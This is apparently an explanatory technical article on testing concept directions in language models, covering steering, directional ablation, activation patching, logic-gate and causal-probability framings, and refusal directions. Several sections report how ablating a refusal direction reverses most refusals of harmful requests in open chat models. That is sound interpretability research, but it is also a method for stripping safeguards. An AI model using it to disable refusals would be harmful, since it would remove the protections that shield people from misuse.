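# Necessity and sufficiency tests of concept directions in language models

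## What does it mean to add or remove a concept direction?

A concept direction is a vector inside a language model that researchers propose as the model's representation of a concept, such as the truth of a statement, or the cause of a behaviour, such as refusing a request. They usually test such a proposal by removing the direction while the model runs to see whether the behaviour stops, and by adding it to see whether the behaviour appears. The two results often disagree, and understanding why requires knowing how each experiment changes the numbers inside the model.

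### The residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turn each token into a vector, and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and the larger Llama-3.3-70B has 80. Each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector.

The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and that layers use to pass information to one another. It has 4,096 dimensions in Llama-2-7B and 8,192 in Llama-3.3-70B. A layer's output stays in the sum for all later layers unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative.

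Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which run in parallel and copy information from one token position to another, so the vector at the end of a sentence can hold information about its beginning. The second, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. If x is the residual stream at the start of a layer, attention turns it into x̃ = x + Attn(x), and the MLP turns that into x̃ + MLP(x̃). The values of these vectors on a particular prompt are the model's activations.

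A concept direction r is a vector with as many entries as the residual stream has dimensions. The dot product r·x, computed by multiplying matching entries and summing, measures how strongly an activation x expresses the concept. Zhao (2026) defines a linear feature this way in *From Approximation to Emergence*. When r has length one, r·x is the component of x along r.

### Two ways to find a direction

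The simpler method is the difference of means. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations of each group, and subtracted one average from the other. The resulting vector points from one average to the other, and its length is the distance between them.

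The other method trains a linear probe, a classifier that predicts from a weighted sum w·x whether the concept is present, and uses the weight vector w as the direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that the difference of means depends only on the centres of the two groups, while a logistic-regression probe (the usual kind) is fitted to all the training activations to separate the groups as well as possible.

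The two methods can give different answers on the same data. Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions. Three prompts with the concept give the activations (2, 0), (3, 1) and (4, 2), and three prompts without it give (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), so the difference of means is (2, 0), which points along the first axis. The first coordinate alone does not separate the groups, because the value 2 occurs in both. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first separates them, giving 2 for every activation with the concept and 0 for every activation without it. A probe therefore learns the direction (1, −1), which is at 45° to the difference of means.

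The gap comes from the spread along the diagonal (1, 1), which is unrelated to the concept. The probe tilts to cancel this spread. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, describe the same situation with a truth direction and a second, unrelated feature that is not at right angles to it. They also prove that, with unlimited data and the same spread in both groups, logistic regression finds the direction Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), where μ₊ and μ₋ are the group averages and Σ is the covariance within the groups. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ shrinks the difference of means along axes where activations vary a lot and magnifies it where they vary little.

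That correction helps with classification but can make an intervention worse. In the example, adding (2, 0) moves the centre of the group without the concept, (1, 1), to the centre of the group with it, (3, 1). A step from (1, 1) along the probe's direction, (1, −1), that changes the probe's output by the same amount ends at (2, 0), on the edge of the group with the concept. If later layers use the first coordinate, this step has a weaker effect, because it changes that coordinate by 1 instead of 2.

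Marks and Tegmark found a gap of this kind in a real model. They derived both directions from true and false statements about cities, then added them to the model's activations for false statements about Spanish vocabulary and subtracted them for true ones. On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means that the model labels a false statement true as confidently as it does a true one, or the reverse. In LLaMA-2-13B, the two directions classified the statements about equally well, but the probe's direction scored only 0.13 for turning false into true and 0.19 for turning true into false, while the difference of means scored 0.77 and 0.90. Most of the gap disappeared in the 70B model, where the probe's direction scored 0.55 and 0.99 and the difference of means scored 0.58 and 0.89.

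The effect of intervening along a probe's direction depends on how the probe was fitted. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied linear regression with a penalty λ on large weights. The fitted weight along each principal axis of the activations is cov/(σ² + λ/n), where cov is the covariance with the target, σ² is the variance along that axis and n is the number of examples. Without a penalty, an axis along which activations barely vary can get a very large weight from a small chance covariance. They tested this on people's birth years in Llama-2-7B, using as a reference a direction trained directly to change the model's answer. The unpenalised probe was nearly perpendicular to the reference, at 84.7°, and swapping the component along the probe from one person to another did no better than leaving the model unchanged. A penalised probe, with λ chosen for its effect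 under intervention, was 26.3° from the reference, and swapping along it roughly halved the error.

As the penalty λ grows very large, the regression probe's weights become proportional to the covariance with the target. For a yes-or-no target, that covariance is proportional to the difference of means, so the probe's direction approaches that of the difference of means.

Logistic regression and the difference of means often give such similar directions that the choice between them hardly matters. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares the two methods' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For compassion, the average similarity was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 in Qwen, where the two groups of activations overlapped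 more.

### Adding and ablating

Activation addition, also called steering, replaces x with

x′ = x + αr

where the number α sets the strength and sign of the push. Directional ablation replaces x with

x′ = x − (r·x)r

for r of length one. Here the amount subtracted is exactly the amount of r that x contains, so nothing remains along r.

If r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and x = (2, 1), then the component of x along r is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Adding αr with α = 3 gives (3.8, 3.4), whose component along r is 5. Ablation gives (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), whose component along r is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Neither operation changes the part of x perpendicular to r.

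Subtracting a fixed multiple of r is different from ablating r. The table gives the component along r for the same activation and for a second one, (4, −3), whose component along r is zero to begin with.

| Activation | At the start | After adding 3r | After subtracting 3r | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 |

Subtracting a fixed multiple of a concept direction shifts every activation by the same amount along that direction. If an activation's component along the direction is positive but smaller than the amount subtracted, it becomes negative. An activation with no component along the direction also ends up with a negative one. Ablation sets the component to zero, so it changes the first activation and leaves the second as it was.

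Arditi and colleagues found that subtracting the refusal vector reduced refusal about as well as ablating it, but made the models worse at predicting harmless text. They measured the altered models' loss, where lower is better, on harmless text that the unaltered models had written. For Llama-3 8B, the loss was 0.195 with no intervention, 0.213 under ablation and 0.441 under subtraction. They attribute the larger increase under subtraction to its moving harmless activations, which already have a low component along the direction, far outside their normal range.

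Zero is not a neutral value either. In the earlier six-prompt example, the first coordinate averages 3 with the concept and 1 without it. Ablating the first axis changes both averages to 0, which is below the original average for prompts without the concept. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) makes the same point about switching off whole components of a model, where a popular alternative is to use an average value instead of zero.

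Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, ran both interventions on Llama-3.3-70B, using 100 requests that conflict mildly with common values, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise. The model replied to 42 of them with a clarifying question when it could have answered. Jalal-Kamali took the difference of means between those 42 cases and the rest at layer 40, using half the prompts to fit the direction and the other half to test it. At this sample size, difference of means was more stable than a ridge-penalised alternative. Its directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.29 for the alternative.

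Adding the direction with α = 12 raised the rate of clarifying questions on the 50 test prompts from 40% to 86%. This is a large addition, since the median length of the whole residual-stream vector at that layer was 12.1. Setting α to −12 lowered the rate to 0%. The paper's abstract describes the direction as driving the behaviour from 0% to 86%, but the 0% comes from subtracting the direction, not from the unmodified model. Ablating the direction had a weaker effect, cutting the number of clarifying questions from 21 to 9 on the same test prompts, and from 23 to 5 when the two halves were swapped. The ablation results support only the claim that the behaviour depends mostly on this direction, but someone who mistook the run at −12 for a removal would conclude that it depends entirely on it.

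### Where each intervention goes

Adding and ablating also act on different parts of the model. Arditi and colleagues add their vector at every token position, but only at the layer they took it from. They ablate the direction at every token position, at two points within every layer. Jalal-Kamali likewise adds the vector only at layer 40 and ablates the direction at all 80 layers.

A vector added to the residual stream at layer 40 doesn't need to be added again, because it stays in the sum that all later layers receive. After an ablation, however, later layers can write the component back. Suppose ablation at layer 40 sets the component along r to zero, and at layer 41 an attention head copies 2r from another token position, or the MLP computes it afresh. The component is then 2 again, and the rest of the model runs much as it would have without the ablation. Ablating at every layer removes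 each such rewrite as it occurs. Whether this removes the concept, or only one direction that carried it, is a separate question.

Papers differ in where they add or remove a direction. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, ablate only in the middle third of the model's layers. For addition, they try many combinations of layer and strength on validation prompts and keep the best one. Marks and Tegmark shift activations only at a small group of layers and tokens around the end of the statement, where earlier experiments had suggested that the model stores the statement's truth value.

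The two tests differ in more than sign. Addition adds the same vector to every activation, usually at one layer, and the experimenter can increase its strength until it has an effect. Ablation removes a different amount of the direction from each activation, usually at many layers, and has no strength setting. Addition also needs prompts on which the behaviour is normally absent, while ablation needs prompts on which it normally occurs.

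### How researchers read the results

Researchers usually interpret ablation as a test of whether a direction is necessary for a behaviour (the behaviour fails without it) and addition as a test of whether it is sufficient (adding it is enough to produce the behaviour). Wang and colleagues describe the tests in almost these terms. Arditi and colleagues apply this interpretation to refusal and call their direction both necessary and sufficient in 13 open chat models. Each test can succeed or fail, so there are four possible outcomes.

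| | Adding r produces the behaviour | Adding r does not produce it |
|---|---|---|
| **Ablating r stops the behaviour** | necessary and sufficient | necessary, not sufficient |
| **Ablating r does not stop it** | sufficient, not necessary | neither |

Results in the same cell can differ greatly in strength. For each model, Arditi and colleagues had one candidate vector for every combination of layer and token position after the instruction. They chose the vector whose ablation left the least refusal on 32 harmful validation prompts, among those that met certain conditions. One condition was that adding the vector to harmless prompts brought the average log-odds of refusal above zero, the point where refusing and not refusing are equally likely. The vectors chosen for Gemma 2B and Llama-3 70B both go in the top left cell. Gemma 2B's vector gave log-odds of −14.4 when ablated and 6.7 when added,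 a strong effect both ways. For Llama-3 70B the figures were −7.8 and 0.126, so ablation nearly eliminated refusal, but addition barely raised the odds of refusal above even.

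## What do "necessary" and "sufficient" mean inside a network?

A necessity test removes something from runs that show a behaviour, for example by ablating a direction. A sufficiency test adds or restores something in runs that lack the behaviour, for example by adding a direction. A model with only two quantities is enough to show how a direction can pass one test and fail the other.

### A threshold model

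Suppose a network shows a behaviour whenever a + b exceeds a threshold θ. Here a is the component of the residual stream along the direction under study, and b is the contribution of everything else that carries the concept. In ordinary runs with the concept, a and b are both 1.2, so their sum is 2.4. In runs without it, both are zero.

| Run | a + b | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept present, no intervention | 2.4 | behaviour | behaviour |
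| Concept present, a removed | 1.2 | behaviour | none |
| Concept absent, no intervention | 0 | none | none |
| Concept absent, 1.2 added to a | 1.2 | behaviour | none |
| Concept absent, 2.5 added to a | 2.5 | behaviour | behaviour |

At θ = 1, adding 1.2 to a produces the behaviour, but removing a does not stop it because b alone is above the threshold. The direction is therefore sufficient but not necessary. At θ = 2, removing a stops the behaviour, but adding 1.2 to a does not start it because the behaviour requires both a and b. The direction is then necessary but not sufficient.

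When both contributions are present, removing a lowers the sum from 2.4 to 1.2. When neither is present, adding 1.2 to a raises the sum from 0 to 1.2. If 1.2 is above the threshold, addition produces the behavior but removal doesn't stop it. Otherwise, removal stops the behavior but addition doesn't produce it. When the two contributions are equal, the tests therefore give opposite results at every threshold between 0 and 2.4.

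The two tests can agree if the contributions are unequal. Removing a stops the behaviour if b is at most θ, and adding the ordinary amount of a starts it if a is greater than θ. With θ = 1, a = 1.8 and b = 0.6, the direction passes both tests. If the values of a and b are swapped, it fails both, although it still contributes to the sum in the same way.

The last row of the table depends on the dose, which is the size of an intervention relative to the values the direction takes in ordinary runs. The added 2.5 is about twice the ordinary value of a, and it takes the sum past θ = 2 without b, which a alone never does in an ordinary run. The result shows that the behaviour responds to the direction, but not that the direction is sufficient at its usual strength.

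Subtracting too much can also make a component look necessary when it isn't. At θ = 1, removing a leaves the behaviour intact, but subtracting 2.4 from a makes it −1.2, which cancels b and stops the behaviour. The pattern was similar in Jalal-Kamali's experiment on clarifying questions, where subtracting the direction eliminated the questions but ablating it only made them rarer.

The result also depends on the prompt, because b can be nonzero even when the behaviour is absent. If θ = 2 and a prompt already gives b = 0.9, adding 1.2 to a brings the sum to 2.1 and starts the behaviour. The same addition does not start it on a prompt where b is zero.

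### AND, OR and ADDER gates

If a and b can each take only their ordinary value or zero, the model with θ = 1 is an OR gate, which is on when at least one input is on. With θ = 2, it is an AND gate, which is on only when both inputs are on. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a third type, the ADDER gate, whose output is the sum of its inputs. The paper uses the three gates to describe circuits, which are the connected parts of a model that carry out a particular task, along with the connections between them.

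The toy model has two attention heads, A₁ and A₂, which each add 1 to a sum s unless ablated. The next step computes the output from s, and its formula determines the type of gate. Each gate uses the function ReLU(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The AND gate is ReLU(s − 1) and the OR gate is 1 − ReLU(1 − s). For the ADDER gate, A₂ adds 1.5 and the output is ReLU(s).

| Gate | Neither head active | Only A₁ | Only A₂ | Both heads active |
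|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ADDER | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

A necessity test starts with both heads active and removes one. This turns the AND gate off, leaves the OR gate on, and lowers the ADDER gate's output. A sufficiency test starts with neither head active and restores one. This leaves the AND gate off, turns the OR gate on, and raises the ADDER gate's output.

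The gate an experimenter finds depends partly on what they measure. In the threshold model, removing a halves a + b whatever θ is, so someone who measures the sum finds an ADDER gate. An AND or OR gate appears only when the threshold turns the sum into a yes or a no. Researchers studying refusal have the same choice between measuring the log-odds of refusing and counting refusals.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend continuous measures for exploratory work. They prefer the difference between the right and wrong answers' logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. A component that adds 2 to an answer's logit may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. With a yes-or-no measure, one contributor among many can look like the only one that matters because it pushes the total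 over the threshold.

### Noising and denoising

Activation patching replaces activations in one run with activations the model produced on another prompt. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the model should complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" and "The Louvre is in" with "Paris". If the behaviour being studied is answering "Rome", the Colosseum prompt is the clean prompt and the Louvre prompt is the corrupted one.

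Noising runs the model on the clean prompt and overwrites some activations with those from the corrupted run. If the model stops answering "Rome", those activations were necessary to maintain the answer. Denoising runs the model on the corrupted prompt and overwrites some activations with clean ones. If the model now answers "Rome", those clean activations were sufficient to restore the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

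An experimenter can also patch only the component along a direction r by replacing r·x with its value in the other run. In the threshold model, noising changes a from 1.2 to 0 and denoising changes it from 0 to 1.2. The inserted values come from real runs, so patching cannot produce a dose of 2.5.

Patching reveals only what differs between the two prompts. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can locate the components that distinguish the two people, but it will miss the components that make the answer a country, because those do the same thing in both runs.

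Chen and colleagues prove which gates each method recovers in full. Suppose an experimenter patches the inputs of a gate one at a time:

- **AND gate:** Noising either input turns the gate off, so noising finds both. Denoising one input has no effect, because the other still has its corrupted value.
- **OR gate:** Denoising either input turns the gate on, so denoising finds both. Noising one input has no effect, because the other still has its clean value.
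- **ADDER gate:** Each input changes the output independently, so both methods find both inputs.

Automated circuit searches mostly use noising, and many leave a component corrupted if corrupting it made no difference. On an OR gate, such a search corrupts A₁, finds no change and discards it. Corrupting A₂ then turns the gate off, so the search keeps A₂. If it had started with A₂, it would have kept A₁ instead, so which component looks important depends only on the order in which they are tested.

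Chen and colleagues looked for all three gates in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the answer is "Mary". They classified connections they found only by noising as AND, those they found only by denoising as OR, and those they found by both methods as ADDER. They then removed either one or two connections into the same component and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed.

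Removing two connections had about the same effect as removing one for AND gates, and a much larger effect for ADDER gates. For OR gates, removing one connection had little effect. This OR result is weak evidence, because the researchers had picked out these connections based on noising having missed them. The comparison between one and two removals is more informative, since they did not use it directly to sort the connections.

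The sorting also depends on the relative sizes of the two circuits. If noising returns many more connections than denoising, some ADDER connections will appear only in the noising circuit and look like AND connections. Chen and colleagues therefore gave both circuits the same number of connections.

In these circuits, OR gates mostly joined components with the same function, and AND gates joined components with different functions. For example, induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text, required input both from heads that detect repeated tokens and from heads that copy the previous token. ADDER gates contributed most to the output, so all-or-nothing dependence was not the main pattern.

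The gates also explain why the smallest set of connections that can perform a task differs from the smallest set whose removal breaks it. Performing the task requires every input to each AND gate but only one input to each OR gate, while breaking every gate requires removing only one input to each AND gate but every input to each OR gate. Both sets include all the ADDER inputs. In tests on three tasks, removing circuits found by noising and denoising together did more damage than removing circuits of the same size found by noising alone.

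Denoising can also miss the earlier steps of a computation. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". Noising identifies the words, the head and the neuron. Denoising them one at a time identifies only the neuron, because its clean activation already includes the results of the earlier steps. For the same reason, a direction taken from a late layer can pass a sufficiency test even if the computation that matters took place earlier.

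### Pearl's probabilities of causation

A gate describes one run, but researchers test many prompts and report rates. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined such rates exactly in *Probabilities of causation* (1999). Here x means that the direction is active on a prompt, y means that the behaviour occurs, and x′ and y′ mean their opposites. A subscript marks an intervention, so y_x means that the behaviour would occur if someone made the direction active, and y′_x′ means that it would not occur if someone made the direction inactive.

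- The **probability of necessity** is PN = P(y′_x′ | x, y). Among prompts where the direction is active and the behaviour occurs, it is the share on which the behaviour would not have occurred without the direction.
- The **probability of sufficiency** is PS = P(y_x | x′, y′). Among prompts where the direction is inactive and the behaviour is absent, it is the share on which activating the direction would produce the behaviour.
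- The **probability of necessity and sufficiency** is PNS = P(y_x, y′_x′). Among all prompts, it is the share on which the behaviour would occur with the direction and would not occur without it.

Pearl's example is a firing squad with two perfect marksmen, A and B, who shoot if and only if the court orders an execution. The chance of an order is one half. If the prisoner has died, A's shot was not necessary, because B's would have killed him anyway, so PN = 0. If the prisoner is alive, a shot from A would have been enough to kill him, so PS = 1. PNS is one half, because A's shot makes a difference only when there is no order.

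The threshold model with θ = 1 has the same structure, with the concept replacing the court order. If half the prompts contain the concept, PN is 0, PS is 1 and PNS is 0.5. At θ = 2, PN is 1 and PS is 0, but PNS is still 0.5, so PNS alone doesn't distinguish a redundant direction from one that cannot act alone here.

Pearl proves that the three quantities are related by

PNS = P(x, y) PN + P(x′, y′) PS

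The proof assumes consistency, meaning that setting the direction to the value it already has does not change the outcome. If the behaviour would occur on a prompt with the direction and would not occur without it, then the prompt must belong to one of two groups: prompts where the direction is active and the behaviour occurs, or prompts where the direction is inactive and the behaviour is absent. PN is the fraction of the first group made up of such prompts, and PS is the corresponding fraction of the second.

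Suppose PN is 0.2, PS is 0.9, and 500 of 1,000 prompts show the behaviour while the other 500 lack it. Removing the direction stops the behaviour on 100 of the prompts that show it, and adding the direction starts it on 450 of those that lack it. The behaviour therefore changes on 550 of the 1,000 prompts, so PNS = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55. PNS would also be 0.55 if PN were 0.9 and PS were 0.2, or if both were 0.55.

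PN and PS depend on different features of a system. Pearl shows that adding an independent way of blocking the behaviour does not change PN, because PN counts only cases in which the behaviour occurred, so nothing blocked it. Adding an independent alternative cause does not change PS, because PS counts only cases in which the behaviour was absent, so the alternative was inactive. If a direction has some effect, a low PN suggests that other routes can sustain the behaviour. A low PS suggests that something else the behaviour requires is missing, or that something is blocking it.

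### Where experiments depart from the definitions

In one respect, these definitions suit language models better than the medical and legal cases Pearl developed them for. An experimenter can run the same prompt with and without a direction, whereas nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug. If the model always picks its most likely next token, its output is repeatable and the experimenter can observe both outcomes.

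Average rates alone do not determine PN. In another of Pearl's examples, a gambler bets on a fair coin and wins half the time, whether the bet is heads or tails. After any win, the opposite bet would have lost, so PN is 1. If a bookmaker ignored the bet and paid out at random half the time, the averages would be the same but PN would be 0. Likewise, ablation could leave the overall rate of a behaviour unchanged while removing it on many prompts and producing it on many others. This is one reason to score each example separately, as *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) does for models that process images and text.

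The advantage shrinks when the model samples its tokens at random, as chat models usually do. Suppose that one prompt produces the behaviour in 70% of runs normally and in 20% after ablation. The bounds in Tian and Pearl's *Probabilities of Causation: Bounds and Identification* (2000) place the probability of necessity (PN) between 0.71 and 1. PN equals the lower bound, (0.7 − 0.2)/0.7 ≈ 0.71, if activating the direction never prevents the behaviour, an assumption called monotonicity.

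The answer changes if outcomes remain random even when all their causes are fixed, as in the systems covered by *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026). If such a system has no hidden causes, PN is the chance that the behaviour is absent without the direction, here 0.8, because the outcome of the ordinary run carries no information about the random choices in the ablated run.

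Pearl's definitions also treat the direction as either active or inactive, but the activation's component along it can take any value. In the threshold model with θ = 2, adding 1.2 gives a PS of 0 and adding 2.5 gives a PS of 1, though both count as "making the direction active". A reported PS is therefore incomplete without the amount added.

Ablation can also violate the consistency condition, because the direction's component may not be zero on prompts without the concept. The violation may be small in practice, since ablating the refusal direction only slightly worsened Llama-3 8B's predictions of harmless text. Patching in a value from a real run without the concept reduces the problem, though that value may not match the rest of the prompt.

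Also, x has to mean the same thing in both tests. If an experimenter adds a direction at one layer but ablates it at every layer, the resulting PN and PS describe different interventions. Putting them into Pearl's identity does not give the PNS of either intervention.

The identity also requires the proportions of the two groups of prompts. Researchers usually choose these themselves, for example by collecting equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. If 90% of the 1,000 prompts in the earlier example had shown the behaviour with the direction active, and the other 10% had lacked both, PNS would have been 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.27 instead of 0.55.

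PS is undefined when the group it is calculated from is empty. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes a model of loan decisions in which the PS of an applicant's gender is undefined because the model contains no women with bad credit who received a loan. The PS of a concept direction is also undefined if the direction is active on every prompt.

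### Overdetermination and INUS conditions

Even a perfect removal can fail to reveal a cause. The philosopher J. L. Mackie's *Causes and Conditions* (1965) explains why many ordinary causes are neither necessary nor sufficient. His example is a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. It was not sufficient either, because the house would not have caught fire without flammable material nearby, or if a sprinkler had been in the right place.

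The short-circuit was an indispensable part of one combination of conditions that was enough to start a fire. Mackie calls this an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. In symbols, the fire P occurs exactly when (A and X) or Y holds, where A is the short-circuit, X is the flammable material together with the absence of a sprinkler, and Y is all the other ways a fire could start. Neither A nor X is enough alone.

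Suppose a behaviour occurs when directions a and c are both active, or when a third direction d is active. Then a is an INUS condition of the behaviour, and the result of each test depends on the prompt:

| Active before the intervention | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| a, c and d | remove a | behaviour continues, because d is active |
| a and c | remove a | behaviour stops |
| none | add a | no behaviour, because c is inactive |
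| c | add a | behaviour starts |

An experimenter who only removed *a* from prompts that activate all three directions, and only added it to prompts that activate none, would conclude that *a* was neither necessary nor sufficient. If the experimenter instead removed *a* from prompts that activate *a* and *c*, and added it to prompts that activate only *c*, it would pass both tests.

Mackie accounts for this dependence on circumstances with a causal field, the range of cases within which a cause is supposed to make a difference. Exposure to radiation may explain why a man developed skin cancer when he had not had it before, but it cannot explain why he developed it when other men with the same exposure did not. Similarly, a direction that is equally active on all harmful requests may explain why a model refuses more harmful requests than harmless ones, but not why it refuses some harmful requests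 and answers others.

The model's weights are also part of the causal field. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked circuits in two language models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, during further training. Many important components changed, even for a task where the model's accuracy started above 85%. So a direction that passes a test before such training may fail it afterwards.

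Overdetermination occurs when two causes are present and either would have been enough. In two of Mackie's examples, lightning and a cigarette butt set a barn alight at the same moment, and two bullets pierce a man's heart simultaneously. Removing only one bullet would not save the man, but removing both would. Mackie thinks that people hesitate to say that either bullet caused the death, and that the ordinary concept of a cause does not settle whether either did.

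Pearl draws on the philosopher Ned Hall's distinction between dependence and production. If either of two switches can power a light and both are on, the light does not depend on either switch alone, but each switch still helps produce it. Pearl suggests that the probability of necessity (PN) corresponds to dependence and the probability of sufficiency (PS) to production. This would explain why people count both switches as causes even though a removal test identifies neither as one.

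*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that simultaneous redundant causes are rare in everyday life but very common in neural networks. One piece of evidence is that engineers can delete many of a model's weights, or train a smaller model to imitate it, with little loss of performance. This shows that networks have spare capacity, but not that any particular direction has a substitute.

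Pearl also describes a way to reveal an overdetermined cause. To test one switch, we first disconnect the other from the power source, then turn off the switch we are testing. The light goes out, so that switch counts as a cause. In the threshold model with θ = 1, we set b to zero before testing a. The behaviour still occurs at a = 1.2, and removing a now stops it. Removing a alone had no effect only because b still produced the behaviour.

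A second circuit of Pearl's has the same two switches, but turning on switch 1 also disconnects switch 2. The light still responds the same way to every combination of switches, so PN and PS are unchanged. But when both switches are on, only switch 1 powers the light. This is preemption, in which one cause keeps another from acting. Mueller points out that experimenters may miss the second cause unless they first ablate the one that preempts it.

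In a network, measuring b before and after ablating a can distinguish the two arrangements. If b is 1.2 both times, the two contributions were redundant from the start. If b rises from 0 to 1.2 only after the ablation, b was a backup, like the backup attention heads that Heimersheim and Nanda treat as real OR gates.

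## Why can adding a direction produce a behaviour that does not depend on it?

The refusal direction is the best-known case of a direction that passes both tests. Arditi and colleagues selected each model's direction because it passed them, then confirmed the result on new prompts. This shows that a search can find a direction that refusal depends on, but not that refusal depends on every direction that can produce it. Later experiments found many directions that produce refusal when added but make little difference when removed.

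### Eleven directions for refusal

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal in three chat models. Six categories cover safety, content policy and professional advice, including requests for hate speech or help with a crime. Two cover requests that the model cannot fulfil because they need an ability it lacks or treat it as a person. Two cover requests too incomplete or ambiguous to answer, and the last covers harmless requests that models refuse by mistake. For each category, the researchers took the difference of means between 32 prompts of that kind and 32 benign prompts.

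Directions from different samples of the same category were almost identical, with average cosine similarities above 0.95. Between categories, the similarities in Gemma-2-9B were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. The 11 directions therefore differ by more than sampling noise.

Joad and colleagues tested addition on 100 prompts that a model should refuse and 100 benign ones, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of each group. They tested removal on prompts that the unmodified model refused, counting how many it stopped refusing after ablation.

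| Model | Refusal of harmful prompts after adding one direction | Refusals reversed by removing one direction | Refusals reversed by removing the "pooled" direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 92–100% | 0–14% | 81% |
| Llama-3-8B | 65–100% | 14–39% | 70% |
| Qwen-7B | 50–97% | 1–74% | 87% |

The effects of adding and removing a direction differed most in Gemma. Adding any of the 11 directions made the model refuse almost everything, including at least 93% of the benign prompts, but removing any one of them left most refusals in place. Results were less uniform in the other two models. In Qwen, adding the direction for incomplete requests left the refusal rate unchanged at 50%, so that direction failed the sufficiency test. Removing the direction for mistaken refusals reversed 74% of Qwen's refusals, so that direction came close to passing both tests.

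Joad and colleagues describe the pooled direction as a mixture of prompts from all 11 categories, but in their appendix the three figures in the last column are for directions built from other selections of prompts. The evenly mixed directions reversed an average of 46% of refusals in Gemma, 38% in Llama and 35% in Qwen over five random draws of prompts.

Qwen's 87% comes from a direction built from a single dataset. In Gemma, removing the direction built from the same selection of prompts reversed 76% of refusals, while removing the safety direction, also built from that dataset, reversed only 2%. Mixing categories therefore does not explain why removal works. Each of the three models has a single direction whose removal reverses most refusals, as Arditi and colleagues would predict, but averaging over a few dozen typical refusals does not reliably find it.

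Joad and colleagues' description of the safety direction also conflicts with their table. They write that removing the direction made safety refusals collapse and left about 30–50% of the refusals in the capability and incomplete-request categories. Their supporting data for Gemma match this description. After the removal, the model still refused 0–15% of prompts in the six safety and policy categories and 34–45% in the other four. But the table reports that the safety direction reversed only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals, and the appendix gives 2.5% for safety and policy prompts alone.

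The two experiments probably used different safety directions. If so, the collapse is evidence about a well-chosen direction, and the 1.8% about a typical one. The researchers also cite a fall in mistaken refusals to near zero, but this is weak evidence about Gemma because it had answered all the benign prompts in that test before the intervention.

### Many directions, one decision

Adding a direction and removing it have different effects when it only partly matches the direction the behaviour depends on. Suppose later layers produce a refusal whenever the activation's component along a unit vector u exceeds a threshold, and an experimenter tests another unit vector r, whose cosine similarity with u is c.

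Adding αr raises the component along u by αc. If c is 0.5, doubling the dose makes up for the mismatch. Now suppose that a harmful request puts a component d along u into the activation, so x = du. Its component along r is cd, and ablating r gives

x′ = du − cdr

The component of x′ along u is d − c²d, or (1 − c²)d. If c is 0.5, three quarters of the component remains, and ablation, unlike addition, has no coefficient that can be increased to compensate.

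| Cosine similarity of r and u | Dose of r that matches one unit of u | Component along u left after ablating r |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 19% |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 75% |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 91% |

Ablating r at every layer leaves the same share of the component along u, because each layer's contribution along u loses only the fraction c². With similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, which were typical between Joad and colleagues' categories, 64–84% of the component would remain. Any direction that overlaps moderately with u can therefore pass a sufficiency test if enough of it is added, but fail a necessity test.

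Partial overlap does not explain all of their results. The 227 prompts used to test removal in Gemma came from all 11 categories, yet removing the direction for unqualified professional advice reversed no refusals, even of requests for such advice. That direction, a difference of means, must miss most of what causes refusals in its category.

Joad and colleagues looked for the common decision using sparse autoencoders, networks that express an activation as a sum of a few directions, called latents, from a large learned set. For each of the 11 categories, they ranked Gemma's 16,384 latents by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on benign prompts the model answered. At each of three layers, nearly 900 latents were in the top 1,000 for every category.

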